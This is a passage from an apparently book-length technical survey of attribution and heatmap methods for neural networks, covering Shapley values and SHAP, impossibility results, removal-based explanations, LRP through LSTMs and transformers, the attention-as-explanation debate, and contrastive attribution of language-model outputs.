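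Twenty words have about a million subsets, and every extra word doubles the number. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as inputs grow. Sampling random orders gives an estimate. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values with one particular choice of weights. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, is part of a family called SHAP and needs fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders for similar accuracy. For images, SHAP software usually removes blocks of pixels, because single pixels have far too many subsets.

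The table collects the scores of each word when both words are present.

| Method | "either" | "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| RISE, above the average output | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Linear surrogate, half the weight per missing word | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Any method that conserves the score and treats the two words alike must give each word 0.5 for both detectors, so its scores can't distinguish "both words were needed" from "either would do". Single removal can distinguish them, but it doesn't conserve the score. It also gives both words zero when either would do, just as it does for two words that the model ignores.

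### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit for methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients. They consider someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model would respond if one input feature changed. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might ask whether a classifier reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. The theorem has three main premises.

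- The method is complete: it satisfies conservation, measured from the model's average output on the baseline inputs.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour near the input, it must include models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

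The baseline must also include values outside the range of changes in question, as a black image normally does. Under these conditions, for any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as its output rising or falling with income, no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to tell them apart more accurately than random guessing.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, and consider the models $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = \min(4x,\ 3 - 2x)$. Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The function $\min(x,\ 1 - x)$ is 0 at both points, so its input scores zero, even though its output changes as fast as that of $f$ at $x = 1$. With one input, completeness makes the score depend only on the outputs at the baseline and the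 input, and a flexible model can behave in any way between those points. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. This inference can be wrong. In the small network, if $x_1$ alone produced an output of 2 instead of 3, its Shapley value would be exactly zero, but removing it would still raise the score from 6 to 8.

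The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than $g$, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables. On images, every method was close to guessing, although these tests concerned individual pixels and people read a heatmap by its regions.

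The theorem doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong. An equal split is a defensible way to divide the output of the "either" detector, as long as nobody uses it to predict the effect of removing a word. The gradient remains reliable for very small changes, and all of these methods give the right answer for linear models. The theorem doesn't cover single removal, because single removal isn't complete.

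The most dependable way to find out whether a model reacts to part of its input, such as a watermark, is to vary that part and watch the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 runs would detect a reaction of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works for testing a specific suspicion but not as a general search.

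### Scoring groups

Another way out is to stop insisting on one number per word. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving scores to groups instead. For two words, a single extra number is enough:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is −1 for "either", where one word has the same effect as both, and 1 for "both", where neither word has an effect without the other. But a text of 20 words has 190 pairs, which don't fit into a heatmap.

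Some methods report a set of words or regions and leave out the scores. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for the smallest set that is enough to produce the same prediction. Either set would distinguish the detectors:

| | "either" | "both" |
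|---|---|---|
| Smallest removal that changes the output | both words | one word |
| Smallest set that preserves the output | one word | both words |

Finding such sets is hard because there are so many candidates. If an image is cut into 64 regions, there are about 150 billion ways to choose ten of them. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that helps most, needs at most 2,080 model runs but can miss regions that matter only in combination. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, sample sets of a fixed size, keep the best ones, and shift later samples towards regions that often appear in them. They tested the sets on two models that answer questions about pictures, using cases where the models had reported things that weren't there. Applying a single mask corrected 94% of these answers for one model and 96%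 for the other. However, a yes-or-no answer can also flip because a half-masked picture is unusual.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Every method in this section can produce inputs unlike those the network was trained on. For example, ordinary training photographs don't have grey squares in them. If the network's score falls when a grey square covers part of a photograph, the square may have hidden evidence, or the network may respond erratically to such pictures. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier can mistake an oval piece of an image on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but Covert and colleagues note that it doesn't remove something as large as a mountain.

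Language models have a similar problem. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the word "the", marked as coming later than the start of the text. The model's top prediction for the next word was another "the". A removal effect calculated from such output would do little to explain how GPT-2 handles normal sentences.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses a procedure called input reduction, which deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words that remain are not always the ones a reader would expect to matter. In one example, a model that answers questions about a paragraph gave the correct answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. After input reduction shortened the question to "did", the model gave the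 same answer with 91% confidence.

Questions about paragraphs and questions about pictures both shrank to an average of 2.3 words. On 200 paragraph questions that the model had answered correctly, people's scores fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw only the shortened question. On picture questions, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. People showed little preference for the shortened questions over versions of the same length with words deleted at random.

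Feng and colleagues put part of the blame for implausible removal scores on the models. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named practice sites for two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, no person could tell which team the question meant, but the model still answered correctly, with about 90% confidence. A heatmap that leaves "Broncos" dark looks implausible but is faithful to the model, which hardly used the word.

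The later steps are harder to interpret. In another example, deleting one unimportant word from a question changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the models never having been trained to be unsure about nonsense. If so, the model's answer to "did" may have little to do with how it answers the full question. But perhaps the paragraph contained only one likely answer and the model never needed the question. The output alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

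### Realistic fillings and retrained models

One reply is to keep the altered input realistic, as prediction difference analysis tries to do. Covert and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that the only way to remove features consistently with the rules of probability is to average the model's predictions over possible replacements, weighting each by its probability given the features that remain.

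However, realistic fillings have a serious drawback: they can restore what was removed. Suppose that "San" and "Francisco" each occur in half of all texts, always together, and that a model outputs 1 if a text contains "Francisco" and ignores "San". If "Francisco" is removed, a good filling program will use "San" to restore it, so the removal effect is zero for the only word the model uses. Shapley values with the same fillings give each word 0.25, so "San" gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. The same problem would occur in a photograph if a program replaced a Pomeranian's removed face with a new one.

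Kernel SHAP normally fills gaps with values from other examples, independently of the rest of the input. This gives "Francisco" 0.5 and "San" 0, which is correct for this model, but it requires running the model on texts that never occur, where "San" appears without "Francisco". Realistic fillings are better for finding which parts of an input carry information about the prediction. Independent fillings are better for finding which parts the model's computation responds to, if the model's output on unusual inputs can be trusted.

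Another response is to change the model so that partial inputs are no longer unusual. Feng and colleagues continued training their models with an added objective that maximized uncertainty on the words left after input reduction. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The average number of words left rose from 2.3 to 5.0 for questions about paragraphs, but only from 2.3 to 2.9 for questions about pictures, so the change only partly solved the problem.

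Vafa and colleagues instead trained models on texts with randomly missing words. In one test, a model had to predict whether a sequence of 17 random binary digits contained more ones or zeros. A model trained only on complete sequences was far too confident after seeing a few digits, while one trained with gaps was suitably unsure. Both did equally well on complete sequences. Training GPT-2 with missing words stopped it from repeating "the", without making it worse at predicting words from full contexts.

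A heatmap made after retraining explains the retrained model, which may use its inputs differently from the original even if both are equally accurate. This matters little to a developer who can retrain a model before release, because people will then use the model that the heatmap explains. An outsider studying a finished commercial model can't retrain it, and must choose between leaving unrealistic gaps in the input and filling them with content that may restore the removed evidence.

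## Word sequences: recurrent networks, attention and transformers

A word's contribution depends on its neighbours, but a heatmap gives each word only one score. For example, deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the opinion, while deleting "good" removes it. A word's score is usually the sum of the scores for the components of its embedding, so it can be near zero when large positive and negative values cancel. A harder problem is that most models of ordered text multiply computed quantities together, while the basic LRP rules only handle weighted sums.

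### Topics of newsgroup posts

The convolutional network that Arras and colleagues used to classify newsgroup posts by topic avoids such multiplication. The network keeps only the strongest response of each two-word filter, so LRP gives all of that filter's relevance to the position where the response occurred. After training on 11,314 posts spread evenly over twenty topics, the network correctly classified 80.2% of 7,532 other posts.

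To compare LRP with squared gradients, they deleted up to 50 words from each of 4,963 longer posts, by setting the words' embeddings to zero, and ran the network again. In correctly classified posts, they started with the words that scored highest for the true topic. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP's ranking, more slowly with the squared gradient's, and slowest with random deletion. In misclassified posts, they started with the words that scored lowest for the true topic. LRP raised accuracy most, because its negative scores mark words that count against the topic. Squared gradients did worse than random deletion, because they are never negative and their lowest scores mark words that hardly matter either way. This is a fair criticism of squared gradients, but gradient times input has signs and would have been a stronger comparison.

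Arras and colleagues also drew maps for a linear classifier that only uses word counts. Its accuracy, 80.1%, was practically the same as the network's, but it gave large scores to "the", "is" and "of". One of its top words for the topic of space was "henry", because 79% of that name's 201 occurrences in the training posts came from the space group. The network's top words were more closely related to the topics. The network also gave relevance to "weightlessness", which never occurred in training, because the word's embedding carries information about its meaning. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is easier to explain. But a linear classifier's contributions are little more than weight times input, so the odd scores probably reflect how the classifier works rather than a fault in the map.

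### Gates in recurrent networks

A filter over two words can't link "not" to an adjective ten words later. Recurrent networks can, and the most common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), does it with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each word and multiplies by some other quantity. The network updates each number in its memory as follows:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

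Here $c_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $g_t$ is new content from the current word, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ set how much of each to keep.

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed that in such products the signal ($c_{t-1}$ or $g_t$) gets all the relevance and the gate gets none. They argue that the gate has already affected the result in the forward pass, by setting how large the product is. Suppose the old memory is 2 with a gate of 0.9, and the new content is 1 with a gate of 0.1. The new memory is $1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9$. If its relevance is also 1.9, the rule for sums passes 1.8 to the old memory and 0.1 to the new content. The current word's share is small because its gate is nearly closed, even though the gate itself receives no relevance.

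But words also set the gates, so a word that only makes the network discard earlier information gets a score of zero, however much that changes the prediction.

Arras and colleagues tested the rule on an LSTM that reads sentences from film reviews in both directions and sorts them into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It classified 46.3% of 2,210 test sentences correctly, or 82.9% when the only classes were positive and negative. They then deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. As with newsgroup posts, LRP was best at identifying the words for and against the true class, and words with low squared gradients had no effect. Over the whole test set, the words with the highest gradient scores for "very positive" included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical", while the top words for LRP included "funnier", "charm" and "polished".

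The maps also show how the network handles negation. In maps for "very negative", "not" and "n't" score positively before words such as "funny" and "good", and negatively before "horrible" and "waste". The network correctly classified the sentence "don't waste your money" as very negative, although its map shows "n't" as evidence against that label. The network seems to have treated "n't" as softening "waste", whereas a person would read the whole phrase as a warning.

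*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) measured these patterns in short phrases, always explaining the class that the network predicted. In 213 phrases such as "not good", which the network classified as negative, the negation scored 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4. In 347 phrases such as "very good", the intensifier scored 1.1 and the positive word 4.5. The positive word therefore opposes the prediction in "not good" and supports it in "very good", as it should. These scores are contributions, though, so −1.4 for "good" doesn't mean that the network would have rated "not" alone as more negative than "not good".

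### Subtraction as a test case

Nobody knows the correct scores for the words in a film review, so *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* also used a task where the correct scores are known. An LSTM with a single hidden unit reads a sequence containing two relevant numbers, $a$ and then $b$, and must output $a - b$. A good explanation should give $a$ a score that rises as $a$ rises, $b$ a score that falls as $b$ rises, and every other input a score of zero. The table shows averages over 50 trained networks. Its last column comes from a separate test on film reviews, where 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting the words whose removal changes the class probability most.

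| Method | Correlation with $a$ (ideal: 1) | Correlation with $b$ (ideal: −1) | Relevance on the two numbers | Word deletion in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% | 97 |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% | −3 |
| LRP, split in proportion to the two values | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% | 15 |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% | 66 |
| Single removal | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% | 96 |

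An equal split does badly because, under the memory equation, it gives half of the memory's relevance to a gate at every step. A number stored ten steps earlier therefore gets less than 0.1% by the direct route through the memory. Single removal probably fails because the network was never trained on a sequence with only one number. Single removal was almost perfect when the task was addition, which doesn't depend on order.

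Gradient times input passes the subtraction test but is clearly worse than LRP on film reviews. The two methods are not equivalent in an LSTM, because it contains gates. Passing the subtraction test is necessary but not sufficient, as its designers say, since a method can handle one linear task and still fail on language.

### Does attention show what mattered?

Attention seems to offer a heatmap for free. In the recurrent models that popularised it, the network computes a vector $h_t$ for each position and a weight $\alpha_t$ for each vector, with the weights adding up to 1. It then predicts from the mixture $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The case for reading the weights as an explanation has these premises:

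1. The weight $\alpha_t$ is the proportion in which the vector at position $t$ enters the mixture.
2. The prediction depends on the text only through the mixture.
3. The vector at position $t$ stands for the word at position $t$.
4. Equal proportions of two vectors have equal influence on the prediction.

If all four conditions hold, the words with the largest weights mattered most. The first two are true by construction in such models. The third is doubtful in a recurrent network, because every $h_t$ can carry information from the whole text. The fourth can easily fail. Suppose one vector has a weight of 0.9 and a contribution of 0 before weighting, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a contribution of 10. The score is then 1, and all of it comes from the word with the smaller weight.

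Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the conclusion directly. They trained LSTMs with attention on film reviews, news, tweets, hospital records, questions about texts, and pairs of sentences, and checked whether the attention weights agreed with other measures of importance. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On a large set of film reviews, τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means that about two thirds of word pairs were in the same order. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks, which suggests that the third premise is the weak one.

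They also tested whether different weights would change the prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times while keeping everything else fixed, and the output often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for questions). The weights they found were often close to the greatest possible difference. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. Changing the weights did change the output for hospital records of patients whom the model judged diabetic, probably because a few words determine that prediction.

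Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the search overwrites the weights of one text at a time, while in a real model the weights come from the same trained parameters as everything else. Weights that no trained model would produce are a poor rival explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible, and judged the difference against the variation between ordinary training runs. They also compared each model with one whose attention weights were all equal. If equal weights work just as well, the task doesn't need attention and nobody should expect the weights to explain much.

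In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze a model's attention weights and imposed them on a simple network. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the simple network. They report that substitute weights did poorly on this test, even where training had found reliable ones. They conclude that the earlier experiments don't rule out attention as an explanation, and that whether it counts as one depends on what one means by explanation.

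The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not ground truth, that a text may have several good explanations, and that their substitute weights might be unlikely under the model. Low agreement with gradients is also weak evidence against attention maps, because a gradient measures sensitivity while an attention weight measures a share of a mixture. The shuffling result is harder to dismiss. It shows that in many cases the weights made little difference to the prediction, so a map of them can't show the reason for the prediction in those cases.

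An attention weight therefore accurately describes one mixing step. It is a reasonable guide to important words if the model processes each word separately before mixing, but it is unreliable if information has already spread between positions. Even in the first case, the weight has no sign and is the same whichever class one wants to explain.

### Attention rollout

In a transformer, information spreads between positions in every layer, so the weights of a late layer say little about the original words. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to follow the mixing back to the input. Let $A_l$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the attention heads, with one row for each receiving token and one column for each source. Rollout counts the skip connection around each attention step as half of the result. It then multiplies the tables of all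 $L$ layers:

$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L\, \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

The matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection. For example, a language model might have two tokens and two layers, with the first token able to attend only to itself. If the second token gives the first a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.6 in layer 2, the shares after halving are 0.4 and 0.3. The second token's final vector then draws $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$ from the first token and 0.42 from the second.

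Rollout handles repeated mixing, but it still assumes that equal proportions have equal influence. It also ignores everything between the attention steps. In a language model, the first token never receives anything from later ones, so its share can only grow with depth. With ten layers like layer 2 in the example, the first word would get 97% of the rollout whatever the text was about. This may partly explain why rollout did worse than random scores when Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested it on a language model in *AttnLRP*. A later version, which did much better, multiplies the attention weights by gradients of the target score, which ties the map to one class. However, it keeps only positive values, so it can't show evidence against a prediction.

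### LRP through a transformer

Applying LRP to a transformer requires rules for the operations inside attention. The attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. It compares one token's query with another's key to get a raw attention score, converts the raw scores into weights with softmax, and uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values.

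*XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so the mixing becomes an ordinary weighted sum and the basic rule applies. This is the same idea as giving a gate no relevance, and it has the same drawback. A word can matter by directing attention to another word, as the words of a question direct a model to the answer in a paragraph, but constant weights give it no credit for this. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* points out that no relevance reaches the softmax under this approach.

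AttnLRP follows both routes, which takes three further rules.

Attention multiplies each value by an attention weight. Gradient times input would credit both factors with the full product, doubling the total, so AttnLRP gives each factor half. Achtibat and colleagues justify this with Shapley values. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither contributes without the other, like the words in the "both" detector. An equal split worked very badly in LSTMs, because an LSTM multiplies its memory by a gate at every word and the split halves the relevance each time. A transformer multiplies weights by values only once per layer, and its skip connections let some relevance bypass that product.

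**Softmax.** Let $x_i$ be the raw scores, $s_i$ the resulting weights and $R_i^{\text{out}}$ the relevance that arrives at each weight. The rule is

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big)$$

Raw scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 4 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, $2 \times (4 - 0.88 \times 4) \approx 0.95$ passes back to the first raw score, and the other 3.05 disappears. If the 4 arrives in the same proportions as the weights, nothing passes back, because both tokens supplied equally useful content and it made no difference which one the model attended to.

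Earlier rules forced all the relevance through the softmax and could become numerically unstable. Achtibat and colleagues argue that some of it should disappear, because softmax gives non-zero weights even when every raw score is zero, which acts like a bias. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* shows that their rule is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. Awkwardly, the rule can assign different relevance to raw scores that produce the same weights. Scores of 3 and 1 would receive 1.43 and −0.48, while scores of 2 and 0 would receive 0.95 and 0.

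Transformers repeatedly normalise each token's vector, rescaling it to a standard size. For example, $(3, -3)$ and $(6, -6)$ both become $(1, -1)$. Because stretching the vector doesn't change the result, gradient times input sums to almost zero. Achtibat and colleagues calculate that a linear approximation at this point would lose about 99% of the relevance in every normalisation step. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged, as *XAI for Transformers* had already proposed.

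A vision transformer treats image patches as tokens, so the same rules also produce heatmaps of images. Achtibat and colleagues tested a vision transformer and the language model LLaMA 2, which classified film reviews and predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. They blanked out tokens in order of relevance, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first. The table shows the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area is better, and values are comparable only within a column.

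| Method | Photographs | Film reviews | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP has the best score in every column, but the reasons differ between photographs and text. On photographs, it uses the gamma rule in the linear layers because vision transformers have noisy gradients. Adding the gamma rule to LRP with constant attention weights raises its score from 2.53 to 6.06, so almost none of AttnLRP's advantage on photographs comes from its new treatment of attention. The language model's maps showed no visible noise and the gamma rule was unnecessary, so the gains on text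 come from the new rules.

The gap was widest for Mixtral, a language model that uses extra softmax steps to choose which of its parts process each token. When Mixtral answered questions about a paragraph, AttnLRP's top-scoring token lay inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% when attention weights were treated as constant. This test measures plausibility, since a model may also need words outside the answer, but the large difference suggests that the older rules work much less well in such a network.

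Because relevance passes through every layer, AttnLRP also scores the units inside the network. The small language model Phi-1.5 continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant units responded to texts about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that unit off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model gave an answer about a candy store. This confirms that the method can find units with some control over the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much the cold unit mattered, because they changed both units together.

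### Where a word stands

A transformer relies on position information to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding. Others, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods assign no relevance to either kind of position information.

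When position vectors are added to embeddings, the remedy is to use the ordinary rule for sums, which divides relevance in proportion to what each part contributes. If an input component of 4 is made up of 3 from the embedding and 1 from the position, a relevance of 4 divides into 3 and 1. For rotations, the method collects relevance from the queries and keys separately in every layer. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its embedding and that of its position.

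On film reviews with LLaMA 2, this lowered an error measure for deletion tests from 7.63 with AttnLRP to 6.52. Position relevance alone reached 6.79, so it carries information that the older maps left out. For a much smaller model, the combined method cut the error by 39% on one test but did slightly worse than AttnLRP on another. In vision transformers, the new maps covered more of the object and did better when Bakish and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. When they removed the most relevant patches first, the new maps did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons.

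Their rules conserve relevance for rotated queries and keys, but the displayed map does not, because it leaves out all negative values. It also combines the relevance of a word with the relevance of its position. If "dog" is highlighted, a reader can't tell whether the model relied on the word or on its coming first, unless the two maps are shown separately.

### One rule per operation

The available software for AttnLRP needs an adapted copy of each model, so it supports only a few popular designs. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead define rules for the elementary operations that make up a network, such as adding, multiplying and reshaping arrays. Their method, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations and needs no model-specific code.

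The main obstacle is that deep learning software records each operation but stores only the values it needs to compute gradients later. For $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1 whatever the inputs, so the software doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of $c$ between them. When these values are missing, DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder (a "promise") and continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then fills in the postponed relevance.

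Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for images, text and sound, including Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. The rules covered 31,440 of the models' 31,465 operations. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a deletion test on a vision transformer, where DynamicLRP ran about 60% faster but used more memory. Lee and Millan Arias stopped relevance from passing through the softmax for this comparison, so it doesn't test the rule that distinguishes AttnLRP from its predecessors.

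Having a rule for an operation also doesn't show that the resulting map is faithful. Explaining a model one operation at a time makes the scores depend more on how someone wrote the program. For example, splitting the score equally between the two factors at each multiplication gives different results for $(ab)c$ and $a(bc)$, and a programmer may choose between the two for speed.

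## Generated text: explaining one word or one answer

A classifier makes one prediction per input, but a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes. The input to each prediction is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Anyone drawing a heatmap of an answer therefore has to choose which prediction to explain and how to treat the parts of the input that the model wrote itself.

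### One token or a whole answer

The simplest thing to explain is the prediction of a single next token. Vafa and colleagues use a sentence in which the Supreme Court on Tuesday rejects a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. The smallest set of words from which GPT-2 can predict "constitutionality" is "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". Every other word has its own smallest set, so a twenty-word sentence needs twenty explanations.

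For a whole answer $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to a prompt $X$, the usual target is the logarithm of its probability, which is a sum over the tokens:

$$\log p(r_1, \dots, r_n \mid X) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(r_t \mid X, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds up its scores over the tokens in the same way. Removal methods keep the answer fixed. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, runs the model with and without part of the prompt but uses the same stored answer, including its earlier tokens, in both runs. The result measures how much less likely this answer becomes, not what the model would have written instead.

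### When output becomes input

Suppose a prompt reads "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5", and the model writes "12" and then "7". The "7" depends on the "5" in the prompt and on the "12" the model has already written. A heatmap explaining "7" over the prompt alone might highlight only "5", although the model also needed "3" and "4" to produce "12".

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that most methods score the prompt separately for each generated token and add up the scores, ignoring the influence of one generated token on another. If the model writes an aside that doesn't affect the result, the sum counts the prompt tokens that influenced the aside as fully as those that influenced a necessary step.

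Their method, CAGE, keeps the scores between generated tokens. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated token's sources add up to 1. Say "12" draws 0.5 each from "3" and "4", while "7" draws 0.6 from "12" and 0.4 from "5". Then "3" and "4" each contribute $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to "7", and "5" contributes 0.4. If $A$ is the table of direct shares, the totals over all routes are

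$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where each further power adds routes that are one step longer. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this improved faithfulness scores by up to 40% on average.

Like attention rollout, CAGE assumes that shares can be multiplied along a route. It also drops negative scores, which is a serious loss for text. For example, the instruction "do not use commas" matters because it makes a comma less likely, so CAGE would not highlight it. Walker and Ewetz reply that negative scores would make the totals unstable as they pass from token to token, and they present the graph as an abstraction rather than a record of the model's internal computation.

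Chains of influence get longer when models reason at length or work as agents. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces scores back through the turns of an agent's conversation, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) scores how much the sentences of a model's written reasoning contribute to its final answer.

### One word rather than another

A next word has to meet many requirements at once. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", which is an "-ing" form, something dogs do and something people want to stop. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) argue that an ordinary heatmap mixes the evidence for all these requirements. It often highlights only the last word, here "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing".

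They propose explaining a choice between two tokens. The contrastive target is the logit of the token the model wrote minus the logit of an alternative, called the foil:

$$S_{\text{written}} - S_{\text{foil}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{written}}}{p_{\text{foil}}}$$

The word "dog" stands out when the foil for "barking" is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking". For gradient times input, the contrastive map is the map for "barking" minus the map for the foil. If "from" contributes 3 to both "barking" and "crying", it scores 0. If "dog" contributes 2 to "barking" and 0.5 to "crying", it scores 1.5.

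Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an ordinary logit map can highlight words that made no difference to the choice. As the equation shows, the contrastive target cancels such effects. However, the map then depends on the foil, so whoever publishes the map has to state the foil.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences where grammar determines the right word. For instance, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive maps ranked the decisive word higher than ordinary maps did, and ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. The gain tended to be larger when the decisive word was further from the predicted word. This tests plausibility, since a model could choose the right pronoun for another reason.

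Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The maps improved accuracy only slightly, even though the contrastive ones compared the same two words the students were choosing between.

### Explaining failures on real benchmarks

The foil is especially useful when a model makes a mistake, because one can ask why it wrote the wrong token instead of the right one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked this about failures on four common benchmarks, using small Qwen3 models.

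| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Share analysed | Average input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | multi-step tasks with tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | programming | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Four large language models were asked to identify the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases.

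For the foil, they chose the highest-ranked of the model's ten most likely tokens at that position that corrected the answer. If none did, they tried the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model, then searched by hand. They kept only failures where the wrong token's logit exceeded the foil's by more than 1, which corresponds to odds of at least 2.7 to 1.

The study excluded most failures. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds had no suitable foil. On EvalPlus, the most common reason for exclusion was that the first wrong token couldn't be identified, which ruled out 43%. The study therefore covers mistakes that depend on a single token and mostly leaves out those that build up gradually, which may be harder to explain.

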